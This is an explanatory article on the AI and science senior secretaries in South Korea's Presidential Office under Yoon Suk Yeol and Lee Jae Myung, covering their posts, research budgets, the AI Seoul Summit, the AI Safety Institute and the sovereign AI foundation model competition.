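# AI and science secretaries in South Korea's Presidential Office, from Yoon Suk Yeol to Lee Jae Myung

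## What do the president's AI and science secretaries do?

The Presidential Office is the South Korean president's personal staff, which gives advice, prepares the president's decisions and keeps the ministries following them. Since January 2024 it has included a senior secretary for science or for artificial intelligence (AI). President Yoon Suk Yeol created the first of these posts, the Senior Secretary for Science and Technology, to drive an overhaul of research policy, and appointed Park Sang-wook, an academic who studies science policy. Lee Jae Myung, who became president in June 2025, set up a Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning instead. Ha Jung-woo, who came from the internet company Naver, held that post until April 2026, when he left to run for parliament. Lee Hae-min, a member of the National Assembly who had earlier worked at Google, took over on 1 September 2026.

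A "secretary" here is a presidential aide, not the head of a department as in Washington. A senior secretary (*suseok*) heads one policy field, while a secretary (*biseogwan*) ranks one step lower and handles one part of that field. News reports also refer to the whole staff by its address, which was Yongsan under Yoon and is the Blue House, or Cheong Wa Dae, under Lee Jae Myung.

### From the president down to a secretary

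The chief of staff runs the office and ranks directly below the president. The chief of staff for policy, who oversees the policy aides, ranks next, followed by the senior secretaries and then the secretaries. *Yoon reinstates policy chief post to strengthen grip* (Nam) reports that Yoon initially had no chief of staff for policy and brought the post back in late 2023. *Presidential office names new senior science secretary in R&D push* (Son, 2024) reports that Park joined the staff a few weeks later under the new policy chief, Sung Tae-yoon, and had four secretaries to supervise.

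Lee Jae Myung kept the same reporting structure. His chief of staff is Kang Hoon-sik, and he chose as policy chief Kim Yong-beom, who had worked in the finance ministry and the financial regulator since 1987, according to The Korea Times' *Lee appoints veteran economic bureaucrat as presidential policy chief* (2025). Ha, the aide for AI, reported to the policy chief, as Park had, according to The Korea Times (2025) at the time of Ha's appointment.

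Very little of this is in statute. The Government Organization Act, reprinted in MOLEG's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (the legislation ministry's 2026 handbook), has a two-sentence article on the Presidential Secretariat. It provides for a Secretariat to assist the president, with one chief, and doesn't mention a policy chief or senior secretaries. The Act also requires the number of political appointees in a ministry to be set by law, but it exempts the Secretariat. A president can therefore add or drop an aide's post by decree, without a vote in the National Assembly, which probably helps explain why the science post lasted only one presidency.

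Ministers have legal powers that presidential aides lack. Under the same Act, each minister manages a defined set of affairs, commands the officials who handle them, and can put items before the Cabinet. Ministers also sign the rules their ministries issue, known as ministerial ordinances, and countersign presidential decrees in their field. Their ministries run the programmes that the state funds. The decree that set up the present presidential committee on AI, for example, was issued under the president's seal with the countersignatures of the prime minister and the science minister, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* (2025). Presidential aides may well have worked on the text, but none of them had to sign it.

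An aide has access to the president, who directs the heads of all central government agencies, including ministers, and can suspend or cancel their orders when they are unlawful or unjust. This access gives a senior secretary's requests some weight, although how much depends on the president and the aide.

The council of chief AI officers is a rare public example of an aide coordinating ministries. Its members, mostly vice-minister-level officials, are responsible for AI in their own agencies. The president picks the chair from the members of the presidential committee on AI, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025). The government's AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists the Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning as chair.

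Lee Hae-min chaired the council for the first time on 2 October 2026. In *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*, the Electronic Times reporter 박 (2026) wrote that officers from 42 agencies took part, while earlier meetings had mainly involved 28 agencies of ministerial rank. Lee Hae-min told them that barriers between ministries slow good policies down, and promised to deal with problems on the ground as well as hear each ministry's report. The agenda included the presidential committee's framework for AI legislation, the science ministry's preparations for a public AI service, and the interior ministry's progress on a government-wide data pipeline and its requests for help from other agencies. None of these projects was the senior secretary's own, and although Lee Hae-min could press the officers to cooperate, they kept control of the work and the budgets.

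Aides also present the president's decisions in public. When Yoon's committee on AI first met, in September 2024, Park briefed reporters on its plans for an AI safety institute and an AI law, The Asia Business Daily reported. Such briefings are weak evidence of influence, because an aide who announces a policy may have designed it, argued against it, or only been assigned to read it out.

### Two ways of grouping the work

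Park's office had four secretaries, for research and development (R&D) innovation, AI and digital, advanced bio, and future and strategic technology. The first three were in place by 25 February 2024 and the fourth post was still empty, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appoints Lee Kyung-woo as AI and Digital Secretary*. Lee Kyung-woo, who took the AI post, was a computer scientist at Yonsei University with expertise in machine learning and networks of connected devices. Choi Sun, the bio secretary, was a pharmacy professor at Ewha Womans University who used computer models to design drugs. The R&D post went to Choi Won-ho, a science ministry official who had been the Presidential Office's secretary for science and technology before the reorganisation.

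The AI Future Planning office has a different mix of secretaries. *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다* (정, 2026), a column for the news site inews24, listed among them one each for national AI policy, science and technology research, population policy, and climate, environment and energy.

AI ranks higher in the presidential office under Lee Jae Myung than it did under Yoon. Under Yoon it was one of four subjects in a science office, and the specialist in charge of it, Lee Kyung-woo, stood two steps below the chief of staff for policy. Ha, another AI specialist, stood one step below. AI also kept its own secretary, so it now has someone at both levels. Science had a secretary before 2024, a senior secretary under Yoon, and a secretary again under Lee Jae Myung. Park's office did not cover population or climate. Nobody on 정's list has bio or strategic technology in their title, but ZDNet Korea reporter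 장 (2026) pointed out in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* that the senior secretary still has to advise the president on bio, climate technology, energy and general science policy.

The office's remit was this broad from the start. When Kang announced the new office on 6 June 2025, he said it would aim to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and would also cover advanced technology, population and the climate crisis, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Situation Room Expanded as Control Tower... New AI Secretary Established*. Son (2025) listed much the same duties for Ha in *South Korean president Lee Jae-myung names deputy national security, AI advisers*. The Korea Times, however, called Ha the senior secretary "for AI affairs" and described the job as AI investment and infrastructure. The short label has mostly remained in use, in both Korean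 and English.

On 31 August 2026, the day after the president named Lee Hae-min, 정 argued that the senior secretary is not only an "AI secretary". People had come to see everything in the office as existing for the sake of AI, 정 said, and even the science ministry was behaving like a ministry of AI. Basic research needs ten-year plans, a low birth rate and an ageing population could transform the country, and climate change already calls for adaptation measures. A government with a five-year term is tempted to favour results that voters can see before the term ends, and 정 feared that science, population and climate would lose out to AI.

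정 is clearly right about the formal remit. The claim of neglect is harder to judge because 정 does not compare budgets, staff or decisions across the four fields in the column. 정 was responding to a statement in which Lee Hae-min wrote mostly about AI, but added that Lee Hae-min would probably not put AI before everything else. 장 also left open how someone whose expertise is in AI and digital platforms would handle the wider portfolio.

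### The ministry, the committee and the National Security Office

The senior secretary shares AI policy with three other bodies, and reports in English often blur them together.

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) carries out most AI and science policy. The Government Organization Act lists AI policy among its duties, and the ministry is responsible for the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, formerly headed LG's AI research institute. He oversees projects including AI models built in South Korea, the supply of the specialised chips that run them, and a national AI computing centre. He is also a deputy prime minister. Since a revision in October 2025, the Government Organization Act has required whoever holds his office to coordinate other ministries on science and AI, under the prime minister's orders. The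 senior secretary does the same work on the president's behalf.

The president chairs the presidential committee on AI, where ministers and experts from outside government deliberate. In Yoon's version, the National AI Committee, the Senior Secretary for Science and Technology (Park's post) was a member and served as the committee's secretary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*. Lee Jae Myung replaced it in September 2025 with the National AI Strategy Committee, whose added powers include settling matters between ministries and checking whether they carry out their plans. MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025) described the new committee as the highest body for reviewing, coordinating and deciding AI policy. Its vice-chairs are not the president's secretaries, although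 Ha has now held both kinds of post.

The National Security Office also belongs to the president's staff, but it has its own chief and its own article in the Act, and the science and AI secretaries do not report to it. Under Lee Jae Myung it has three deputy directors, one for defence, one for foreign affairs and unification, and one for economic security and cybersecurity. The office also does some of the work on AI risks. On 28 March 2025 it convened officials from seven agencies, including the intelligence service and the science ministry, to discuss threats such as the "misuse or loss of control of AI systems". They agreed to keep meeting as a standing group, with the intelligence service as its secretariat, according to Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025). A deputy national security adviser chaired the meeting,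 so the science secretaries did not handle this part of the government's AI policy.

In August 2026, 장 summed up the intended arrangement as one in which the Blue House coordinates, the committee works out long-term strategy, and the ministry executes. People in the industry worried that if the committee got involved in the details of projects, or the Blue House in their execution, several offices would review the same project and each decision would take longer. The worry seems reasonable, because the minister, the committee and the senior secretary all have some claim to coordinate the others.

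### Names, titles and dates

Several of these people's names are spelled more than one way in English. Park Sang-wook is "Park Sang-ook" in Son's report for the Korea Herald. Lee Hae-min is also spelled Lee Hai-min, Ha Jung-woo is also spelled Ha Jeong-woo, and Choi Sun is also spelled Choi Seon. Surnames come first and many people share them, so "Secretary Lee" could mean Lee Kyung-woo, Lee Hae-min or Lee Ji-su, and "Senior Secretary Ha" could mean Ha Jung-woo or Ha Joon-kyung, who took charge of economic growth in June 2025.

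Machine translation has added errors. The English version of Hwang (2026), *The Blue House Also Undergoes a Shake-up*, misspells Lee Hae-min's name as "Lee Hye-min" in the headline and gives the job title as "Chief AI Officer", which properly belongs to the agency officials on the council that Lee Hae-min chairs. The same article describes Lee Hae-min's post as "newly created", then names Ha as its former holder in the next sentence. The committees' English names are also confusing. *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) calls Yoon's the Presidential Committee on AI, while the English text of the AI Basic Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) calls Lee Jae Myung's the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy".

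Most recently, Lee Ji-su succeeded Kim Woo-chang as National AI Policy Secretary in November 2026. *靑, 신임 '국가AI정책비서관'에 이지수 전 삼성전자 상무 임명* (문, 2026) reported that Kim had left the day before to return to academic life.

| Holder | Post | Previous job | Dates in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park Sang-wook | Senior Secretary for Science and Technology | Associate professor of science policy, Seoul National University | Named 25 January 2024; end date unconfirmed |
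| Lee Kyung-woo | AI and Digital Secretary | Professor of computer science, Yonsei University | From February 2024; exact start and end dates unconfirmed |
| Choi Sun | Advanced Bio Secretary | Professor of pharmacy, Ewha Womans University | From February 2024; exact start and end dates unconfirmed |
| Choi Won-ho | R&D Innovation Secretary | Science and Technology Secretary, Presidential Office | In post by 25 February 2024; start and end dates unconfirmed |
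| Ha Jung-woo | Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning | Head of Naver's AI Innovation Center | Named 15 June 2025; left April 2026 |
| Lee Hae-min | Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning | Member of the National Assembly | Named 30 August 2026; in office since 1 September 2026 |
| Kim Woo-chang | National AI Policy Secretary | Academic; exact post unconfirmed | Start date unconfirmed; left 1 November 2026 |
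| Lee Ji-su | National AI Policy Secretary | Executive at Samsung Electronics | Since 2 November 2026 |

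## What did Park Sang-wook and Lee Kyung-woo do under Yoon?

Yoon's office announced the post of Senior Secretary for Science and Technology on 30 November 2023, during a dispute with scientists over research funding. The government was cutting its research and development budget for 2024 to 26.5 trillion won ($19.8 billion), a 15 percent cut from 2023, according to Son. By early November the cut had met "stiff opposition" and Yoon was trying to placate researchers, according to Daum News' *Yoon gives full support for essential R&D in science, technology* (2023).

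The budget probably wasn't the only reason for the new post. Until then the senior secretary for economic affairs had overseen science, with one secretary for it, Choi Won-ho. On 13 November, The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office Reviews Internal Organizational Restructuring* described a plan to split science off because work on a new space agency and very large AI models had overloaded the science secretary's team. An official said then that nothing was final. Nine days later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo "Science and Technology Chief Should Be Established"*, Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker in Yoon's own party, publicly called for a senior secretary for science and linked the demand to the budget cuts. Overwork explains why the office wanted another senior aide, and scientists' anger may explain why it went from a tentative plan to an announcement in seventeen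 days.

### A policy scholar and a computer scientist

Yoon appointed Park on 25 January 2024. Park started out as an experimental chemist. For his first doctorate, at Seoul National University, he used X-rays to study catalysts for hydrogen fuel cells, according to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Professor Sangook Park*. In those years he organised an online group of young scientists and engineers who wanted to influence public policy, which drew him into policy research and a second doctorate at the University of Sussex. He later taught public administration, wrote a newspaper column on science policy and sat on several government advisory committees. His research covered innovation policy, hydrogen energy and development aid, but not AI.

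Lee Kyung-woo brought the technical background in AI when he joined in February. The Asia Business Daily reported that he had a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Irvine, had worked on digital television at LG Electronics from 1997 to 2003, and had taught at Yonsei University since 2011.

Yoon's chief of staff, Lee Kwan-sup, introduced Park as someone with a strong will to reform the research system. Park said he would build up the country's abilities in AI, quantum technology and bio, and help Yoon become "a successful science president", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appoints Seoul National University Professor Park Sang-wook*. He said he would study the budget further, speak about it separately and clear up any "misunderstandings".

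### The research budget

On 6 March, Park visited the science ministry's press room and said the government was "not afraid" of an enormous increase for 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Science and Technology Chief* reported. He promised that basic research would not lose out to strategic projects, and ruled out forced mergers of the state-funded research institutes. He also said the government was softening a plan, disliked by researchers, to manage the institutes' work on strategic technologies together.

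A month later, on 11 April, Park and the other senior secretaries offered to resign after the ruling party lost the general election. Park had been appointed 77 days earlier. *The Ouster of a Four-Month Chief Secretary Creates a Void*, a reporter's column in the Asia Business Daily, treated his departure as almost certain and called it another instance of neglect toward science. He stayed, and on 27 June he presented the 2025 research budget.

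That presentation covered the "main" research budget, the part the science ministry allocates. That budget was to rise 13.2 percent, from 21.9 trillion won to 24.8 trillion, 0.1 trillion more than before the cut. The finance ministry still had to add the rest, and Park expected a total close to 30 trillion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Government R&D Budget Nears 30 Trillion Won* (2024). In August the government settled on 29.7 trillion.

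Officials objected when reporters called this a restoration. One at the Presidential Office argued that the 2024 cuts had restructured about 10 percent of the budget, clearing out projects that spread money thinly, and that the new money was going to different things. The August figures give this some support. The three fields the government called "game changers" (AI and chips, advanced biotechnology, and quantum technology) were to get a total of 3.5 trillion won, 0.7 trillion more than in 2024.

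Opposition lawmakers calculated that, after inflation, the 2025 R&D budget was still 4.2 percent, or about 1 trillion won, below the 2023 budget, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's R&D Budget 29.7 Trillion Won* (2024). One of them was Lee Hae-min, who now holds the senior AI post in the Presidential Office. Lee Deok-hwan, an emeritus professor at Sogang University, welcomed the money but said the hasty cuts had damaged scientists' honour and the government had yet to repair it.

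The size of the original cut depends on which 2023 total is used. The government passed a 2023 budget of 31.1 trillion won, and the familiar 15 percent is measured from that figure. The government later reclassified education spending and some other items as non-research spending, which lowered the 2023 total to 29.3 trillion. From that total, the drop to 26.5 trillion is a little under 10 percent, which is still a severe cut for laboratories in the middle of a project. The claim that the 2025 budget set a record is true only if the lower 2023 total is used.

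It's hard to credit Park with the reversal itself, because Yoon had promised on 5 January, almost three weeks before appointing him, to increase research spending drastically. The Asia Business Daily's *Science and Technology Sector Pacified by Yoon* (2024) noted that observers read the promise as an appeal to scientists before the election. The two ministries then drew up the figures. Park may have helped to raise the final sum, since a senior science ministry official said in August, without naming anyone, that support from people in science policy had brought in more money than expected.

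### The AI-Semiconductor Initiative

The AI announcements of 2024 began on 4 April, when the science ministry brought together company heads, academics and officials in a 32-member council on AI strategy. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, chaired it jointly with Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University. The ministry also presented 69 projects, worth 710 billion won that year, to spread AI through daily life, workplaces and public administration. Park came to the launch and promised to work with the members to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers, as The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Public-Private-Academic Joint 'AI Strategy Supreme Threat Council'* reported. (The "threat" in that headline is a translation error.)

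Five days later, on the eve of the election, Yoon announced the AI-Semiconductor Initiative at a meeting with chip companies and ministers. The state would put 9.4 trillion won into AI and AI chips by 2027 and set up a 1.4 trillion won fund for young chip companies. South Korea already dominated the market for memory chips, and Yoon wanted it to do the same in chips designed to run AI. The research money was for memory that can also process data, processors built for neural networks, and chips that imitate the structure of the brain. Yoon also said he would turn the new council into a National AI Committee and oversee it himself. The Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Issue Review Meeting' Hosted* lists Park only among the aides present.

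The presidential advisory council on science and technology formally approved the initiative on 25 April, along with similar plans for bio and quantum technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Promotion of 9 Major Technology Innovation Projects* (2024) again lists the senior secretary among the attendees. The initiative's text does not mention any aide by name, and its cover attributes it to "relevant ministries jointly".

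The best sign that Park did more than attend is a remark he made when he visited the press room in March. He said "we" were preparing a large framework for research that included AI chips, and Yoon announced one a month later. So Park knew of the plan early and probably helped coordinate it, since that was his job. The remark doesn't show whether he shaped the plan's contents or simply used "we" to mean the government.

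### The AI Seoul Summit

South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May as a follow-up to the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online leaders' session on the first day. On the second day, Lee Jong-ho and his British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, hosted digital ministers in person, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

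Park's documented role was to brief the press on 20 May. He said South Korea would promote cooperation on AI safety, urge companies to join in, and raise the issue of unequal access to AI between countries and social classes. He added that officials were still negotiating the wording of the declaration. Park also said that leadership on international AI rules would help South Korea become one of the top three AI countries, so he was presenting the safety summit partly as a step in an economic race. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of the National Security Office, briefed alongside him and said the agenda had expanded since Bletchley to include innovation and inclusiveness as well as safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Summit Lays Foundation for AI G3 Nation Leap*.

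The leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). The next day, representatives of 28 countries and international organisations adopted a ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity, according to *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (Philippine News Agency, 2024). Park's office may have worked on either text, but the only hint is his remark about the wording.

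### The National AI Committee

Park's clearest formal role in AI policy was on the National AI Committee, which Yoon launched on 26 September 2024. Yoon chaired the 43-member committee, and Yeom was vice-chair. The members included thirty people from outside government, ten ministers or officials of similar rank, Park, and the deputy director of the National Security Office responsible for economic security. Park was also the committee's secretary. Five subcommittees, each led by an academic or a figure from outside the ministries, dealt with technology, industry and the public sector, talent and infrastructure, law, and safety and trust.

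Other people presented the plans at the committee's first meeting, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. Yeom spoke about the committee's mission, the new science minister, Yoo Sang-im, spoke about national AI strategy, and a vice minister spoke about AI in industry. The head of the chipmaker SK Hynix set out what companies would invest. Park then briefed reporters on the committee's decisions.

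The largest item was a national AI computing centre, with private investors and a state bank sharing the cost of about 2 trillion won. It was to raise the country's AI computing capacity fifteenfold, to the equivalent of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies had also said they would invest 65 trillion won in AI over four years, and Park offered tax incentives in return. He gave November as the date for the AI safety institute and the end of the year for the AI law. On copyright and privacy, he said the government should keep the core protections but change rules that got in the way of innovation, The Asia Business Daily reported. Yoon had said something similar in his opening speech that morning, so Park's remark is weak evidence of his own view.

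The plan for the computing centre later went through the ministry. Yoo submitted the paper on AI computing that the committee was to approve at its third meeting, on 20 February 2025. According to the paper, South Korean models were at least a year behind American ones, and the supply of computing power was far too small for developing advanced models.

Park's attention extended well beyond AI. In a television interview on 31 October 2024, he said that biotechnology might be reaching people's daily lives even faster than AI and called it the next growth engine after chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nobel Science Prize Possible in Near Future*. On 24 November he set out five reforms for the rest of Yoon's term. They included 100 billion won over ten years for each selected university institute, closer ties between universities and state laboratories, private firms to bring public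 research to market, and entry into Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Break Down Walls Between Universities and Research Institutes* mentions no AI policy among them.

### The AI Safety Institute

Three days after that briefing, on 27 November 2024, the science ministry opened the AI Safety Institute in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The institute is part of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Its job is to study the risks from AI's technical limits, misuse and loss of control, develop ways to test for them, and give the government evidence for policy. It also represents South Korea in an international network of similar institutes.

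In September the Presidential Office had described a body that would specialise in AI-related crimes such as deepfakes, according to Daum News' *Korean companies pledge to invest 65 trillion won in AI*. The institute that opened had a wider remit but no enforcement powers. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, said it would help South Korean companies reduce risks that hurt their competitiveness "rather than working as a regulatory body". He had already talked with European officials about making it easier for South Korean firms to comply with AI rules there. He also planned a study with Japan and Singapore of why AI models answer the same question differently in different languages and cultural settings, as The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reported.

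At the ceremony, 24 organisations signed an agreement to work with the institute on safety research, evaluation and policy. They included Kakao, the telecoms company KT, several leading universities, and Naver, where Ha Jung-woo then worked. The agreement gives the institute access to people who build AI models, which it needs because it is small and new. Some of its research partners are also companies whose products it may evaluate, and it depends on their goodwill because it has no regulatory powers.

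Lee Kyung-woo attended the opening. The ministry's release says the science minister also attended, while The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* lists Ryu Gwang-jun, who ran the ministry's science and technology innovation office. The newspaper includes Lee Kyung-woo among the guests but doesn't quote him or credit him with any part in planning the institute. As the secretary for AI, he could easily have worked on it for months, but there is no evidence either way. The same is true of the rest of his time in office, since the newspaper's reports on the April initiative, the summit and the committee don't mention him.

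### From martial law to June 2025

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and lifted it within hours. The next morning the senior secretaries offered to resign together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All Chiefs and Senior Secretaries of the Presidential Office Resign*. The National Assembly impeached Yoon later that month, which suspended his powers and left his aides working under a series of acting presidents.

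They offered to resign again on 1 January 2025, after the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two judges to the court that would rule on Yoon's impeachment. Choi refused, saying the priority was the economy and stable government, according to FBC News' *South Korea's presidential aides offer to resign amid political crisis* (2025). That month, Choi confirmed that AI, bio and quantum technology were still the research priorities, as in 2024, and proposed a research budget of around 30 trillion won for 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to allocate $20.8 bil. in R&D budget next year* (2025).

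New work on the security risks of AI went to the National AI Security Consultative Group, a standing group of seven agencies under the National Security Office. Wang, who had briefed with Park before the Seoul summit, chaired its first meeting on 28 March 2025. The members were the intelligence service, the privacy regulator, the committee on digital government, and the ministries of science, foreign affairs, defence and the interior. The group's tasks included assessing AI's risks to national security, and a working group of public institutions with AI expertise would support it. The presidential office did not list the AI Safety Institute among the participants. The institute would have suited the working group, since its job already included studying loss of control over AI.

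A week later, on 4 April, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. Fifteen senior aides, including eight senior secretaries, offered to resign that afternoon, but Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, the acting president, refused so that urgent work could continue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *This is to ensure the smooth execution of urgent pending tasks* (2025). Park was presumably one of the eight, though the announcement did not name the senior secretaries. Lee Kyung-woo, one rank lower, was not in the group.

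Both posts ended in June 2025, when Lee Jae Myung took office and reorganised the staff. It is unclear exactly when Park and Lee Kyung-woo left, or whether they returned to their universities.

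## What did Ha Jung-woo want, and what did he do in office?

Lee Jae Myung appointed Ha Jung-woo as his Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning on 15 June 2025. Ha had worked on AI for a decade and was best known for arguing for "sovereign AI", the idea that South Korea should be able to build and run its own AI models and not depend on foreign ones.

### From Naver to the Presidential Office

Ha was born in Busan in 1977 and studied computer science at Seoul National University up to his doctorate. He joined Naver's research arm in 2015, led its Clova AI Research group for three years from 2017, and took charge of Naver AI Lab in October 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*. Naver was then starting to build large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It revealed its first, HyperCLOVA, in 2021 and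 later HyperCLOVA X, which specialises in Korean. The Korea Times reported that Ha led the development of Naver's Korean model and its use in products.

He later directed two more parts of the company, the Future AI Center and Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. His role in any safety work at the Future AI Center is unclear. Under Yoon, he also led a team on the presidential committee for digital government that worked on large AI models for the public sector, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon*. In some months he spoke at more than 40 events held by the government and the National Assembly, where people came to see him as the voice of the AI industry.

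### The case for sovereign AI

Ha's argument begins with the risks of depending on foreign models, one of which is cultural. Bizhankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* gives the example of foreign models that label the East Sea the "Sea of Japan". Most of the world uses that name, so the example is more about a model's viewpoint than its accuracy. Ha was also concerned about power, and described sovereign AI as an answer to "the neo-imperialism of the digital age". In December 2025 he called AI a security asset and said that countries choosing a supplier now consider the risk of dependence as well as price and performance.

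These two risks call for different remedies. A Korean company could correct many cultural errors by training a foreign open model further. The risk of losing access is a better reason to build models at home, because a foreign government can withhold future models, even though it can't easily take back an open model that a company has already downloaded.

The second step concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train large models. Ha thought Korean companies could not match American ones on their own, so the state should buy GPUs and lend them out. Some people feared that a few big firms would get them all, and he replied that public ownership would make fair sharing possible. In *AI War 2.0*, a book he wrote with the technology executive Han Sang-gi while still at Naver, he proposed obtaining 500,000 advanced chips by 2030 and having private companies run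 the data centre, according to Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book*.

In exchange for the publicly funded chips, companies would release their models as open source so that start-ups and researchers could build on them.

The last step was a coalition with other middle powers. A week before his appointment, Ha wrote on Facebook that South Korea could not become an AI power through domestic efforts alone and should lead middle powers that worried about technological dependence. He suggested raising the idea at the G7 summit and agreeing on a plan at the Asia-Pacific summit in October. These countries would also be customers. In The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Aims for Standalone Global No. 3*, he argued that some buyers would choose a Korean system because they trusted the supplier, even if it scored 90 points and cost 110 to 120 won while a Chinese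 system scored 100 and cost 100 won.

Naver, Ha's employer at the time, stood to gain if governments accepted his argument for sovereign AI, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Ha told MLex in *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024) that the company was promoting sovereign AI as a business model and had already won contracts from countries that feared dependence on the superpowers.

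### Cost, neglect and favouritism

Before he became the first director of the AI Safety Institute, Kim Myuhng-joo raised the most obvious objection, that South Korea can't afford to catch up. He expected some demand for models that reflect a country's language and culture, but recommended looking for niches because Korean developers had so much less capital. He also wanted the state to support a consortium rather than particular companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage*.

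Ha partly accepted the point about money. He said in December 2025 that South Korea did not have to beat China in every field, because it had an unusual combination of memory chips, data centres, language models, factories and robots. He cited an index by Tortoise Media, a British outlet, that put the country fifth in AI. He said that if South Korea couldn't become a clear third, it could form a "Top 3 Alliance" with other middle powers. He also wanted to judge countries less by how well their models performed and more by what AI added to their economies and how widely other countries used their technology. These are sensible measures of the benefits of AI, but they make it harder to tell whether South Korea has met the government's goal of joining the top three.

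The Asia Business Daily also reported concerns that too much attention to sovereign AI would cause other areas to be neglected. Bae Kyung-hoon, who shared Ha's views, wanted specialised models for biology and manufacturing. That would spread AI to more fields, but it wouldn't address any worries about science that has little to do with AI.

The complaint about favouritism came within days. On 23 June the president nominated Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, as minister for small businesses, and Bae, from LG, as science minister. Some observers predicted that certain companies would benefit. An official defended hiring from industry, saying the country could recover from its economic crisis only by "discarding the notion" that the government was favouring particular firms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jaemyung Administration Ushers in 'Naver Era' with Consecutive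 Appointments*. The official didn't describe any safeguard against favouritism.

### The national foundation model project

The main test of Ha's ideas was a competition to build South Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. The government launched the competition in June 2025 and wanted models that performed at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). On 4 August, the government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage.

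The design resembles what Ha had proposed. The science ministry gives the teams GPUs, pays for data, and lets them call themselves "K-AI" companies. In return, it expected them to share their results as open source. The ministry planned to reduce the number of teams every six months until 2027, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). The finalists were to receive more than 200 billion won in public money, according to a column in Herald Business.

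The ministry also required teams to build their models "from scratch". Each team had to start with fresh weights, the numbers a model learns during training, and train them itself. In early January 2026 outsiders noticed that Naver's model had a vision encoder very similar to the one in Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into a form that a language model can process. Naver admitted using Qwen's encoder and weights but said it could replace them with its own technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* and the newspaper's later reports. Upstage had faced a separate accusation of copying a Chinese model, but the accuser withdrew it and apologised for not checking properly.

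On 15 January the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver's benchmark scores were high enough to pass, but it failed the independence test, DigitalToday reported. Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said that using an outside encoder was common and acceptable in itself. The problem was that Naver had used another developer's weights without training them further. Naver told the ministry that it had its own encoders only after the evaluation was over, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

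Ryu promised clearer rules for the next round, an admission that the first rules had left room for dispute. Under the new rules, scores would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. He also said that some teams, including LG, had matched or beaten their target models. But each company had set its own target, and Ryu accepted that their models still trailed the world's best.

After two teams lost their places, the ministry invited new applicants to fill a vacancy and let the losing teams reapply. Naver, Kakao and NC AI said they weren't considering applying, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The ministry still found a fourth team, and all four produced models in the first half of 2026.

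Ha's documented part in this is small. A week before the result, he and Bae agreed that the review had to be fair, strict and transparent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Paik Kyung-hoon and Ha Jungwoo Call for "Strict and Transparent Review"*. ("Paik" is a mistranslation of Bae.) The Presidential Office said it did not intervene in individual ministry projects, and the newspaper reported that Ha still felt burdened by the perception that he had ties to Naver. Naver's elimination is good evidence that he didn't protect his old employer in that round, but it has no bearing on how the ministry picked the original five.

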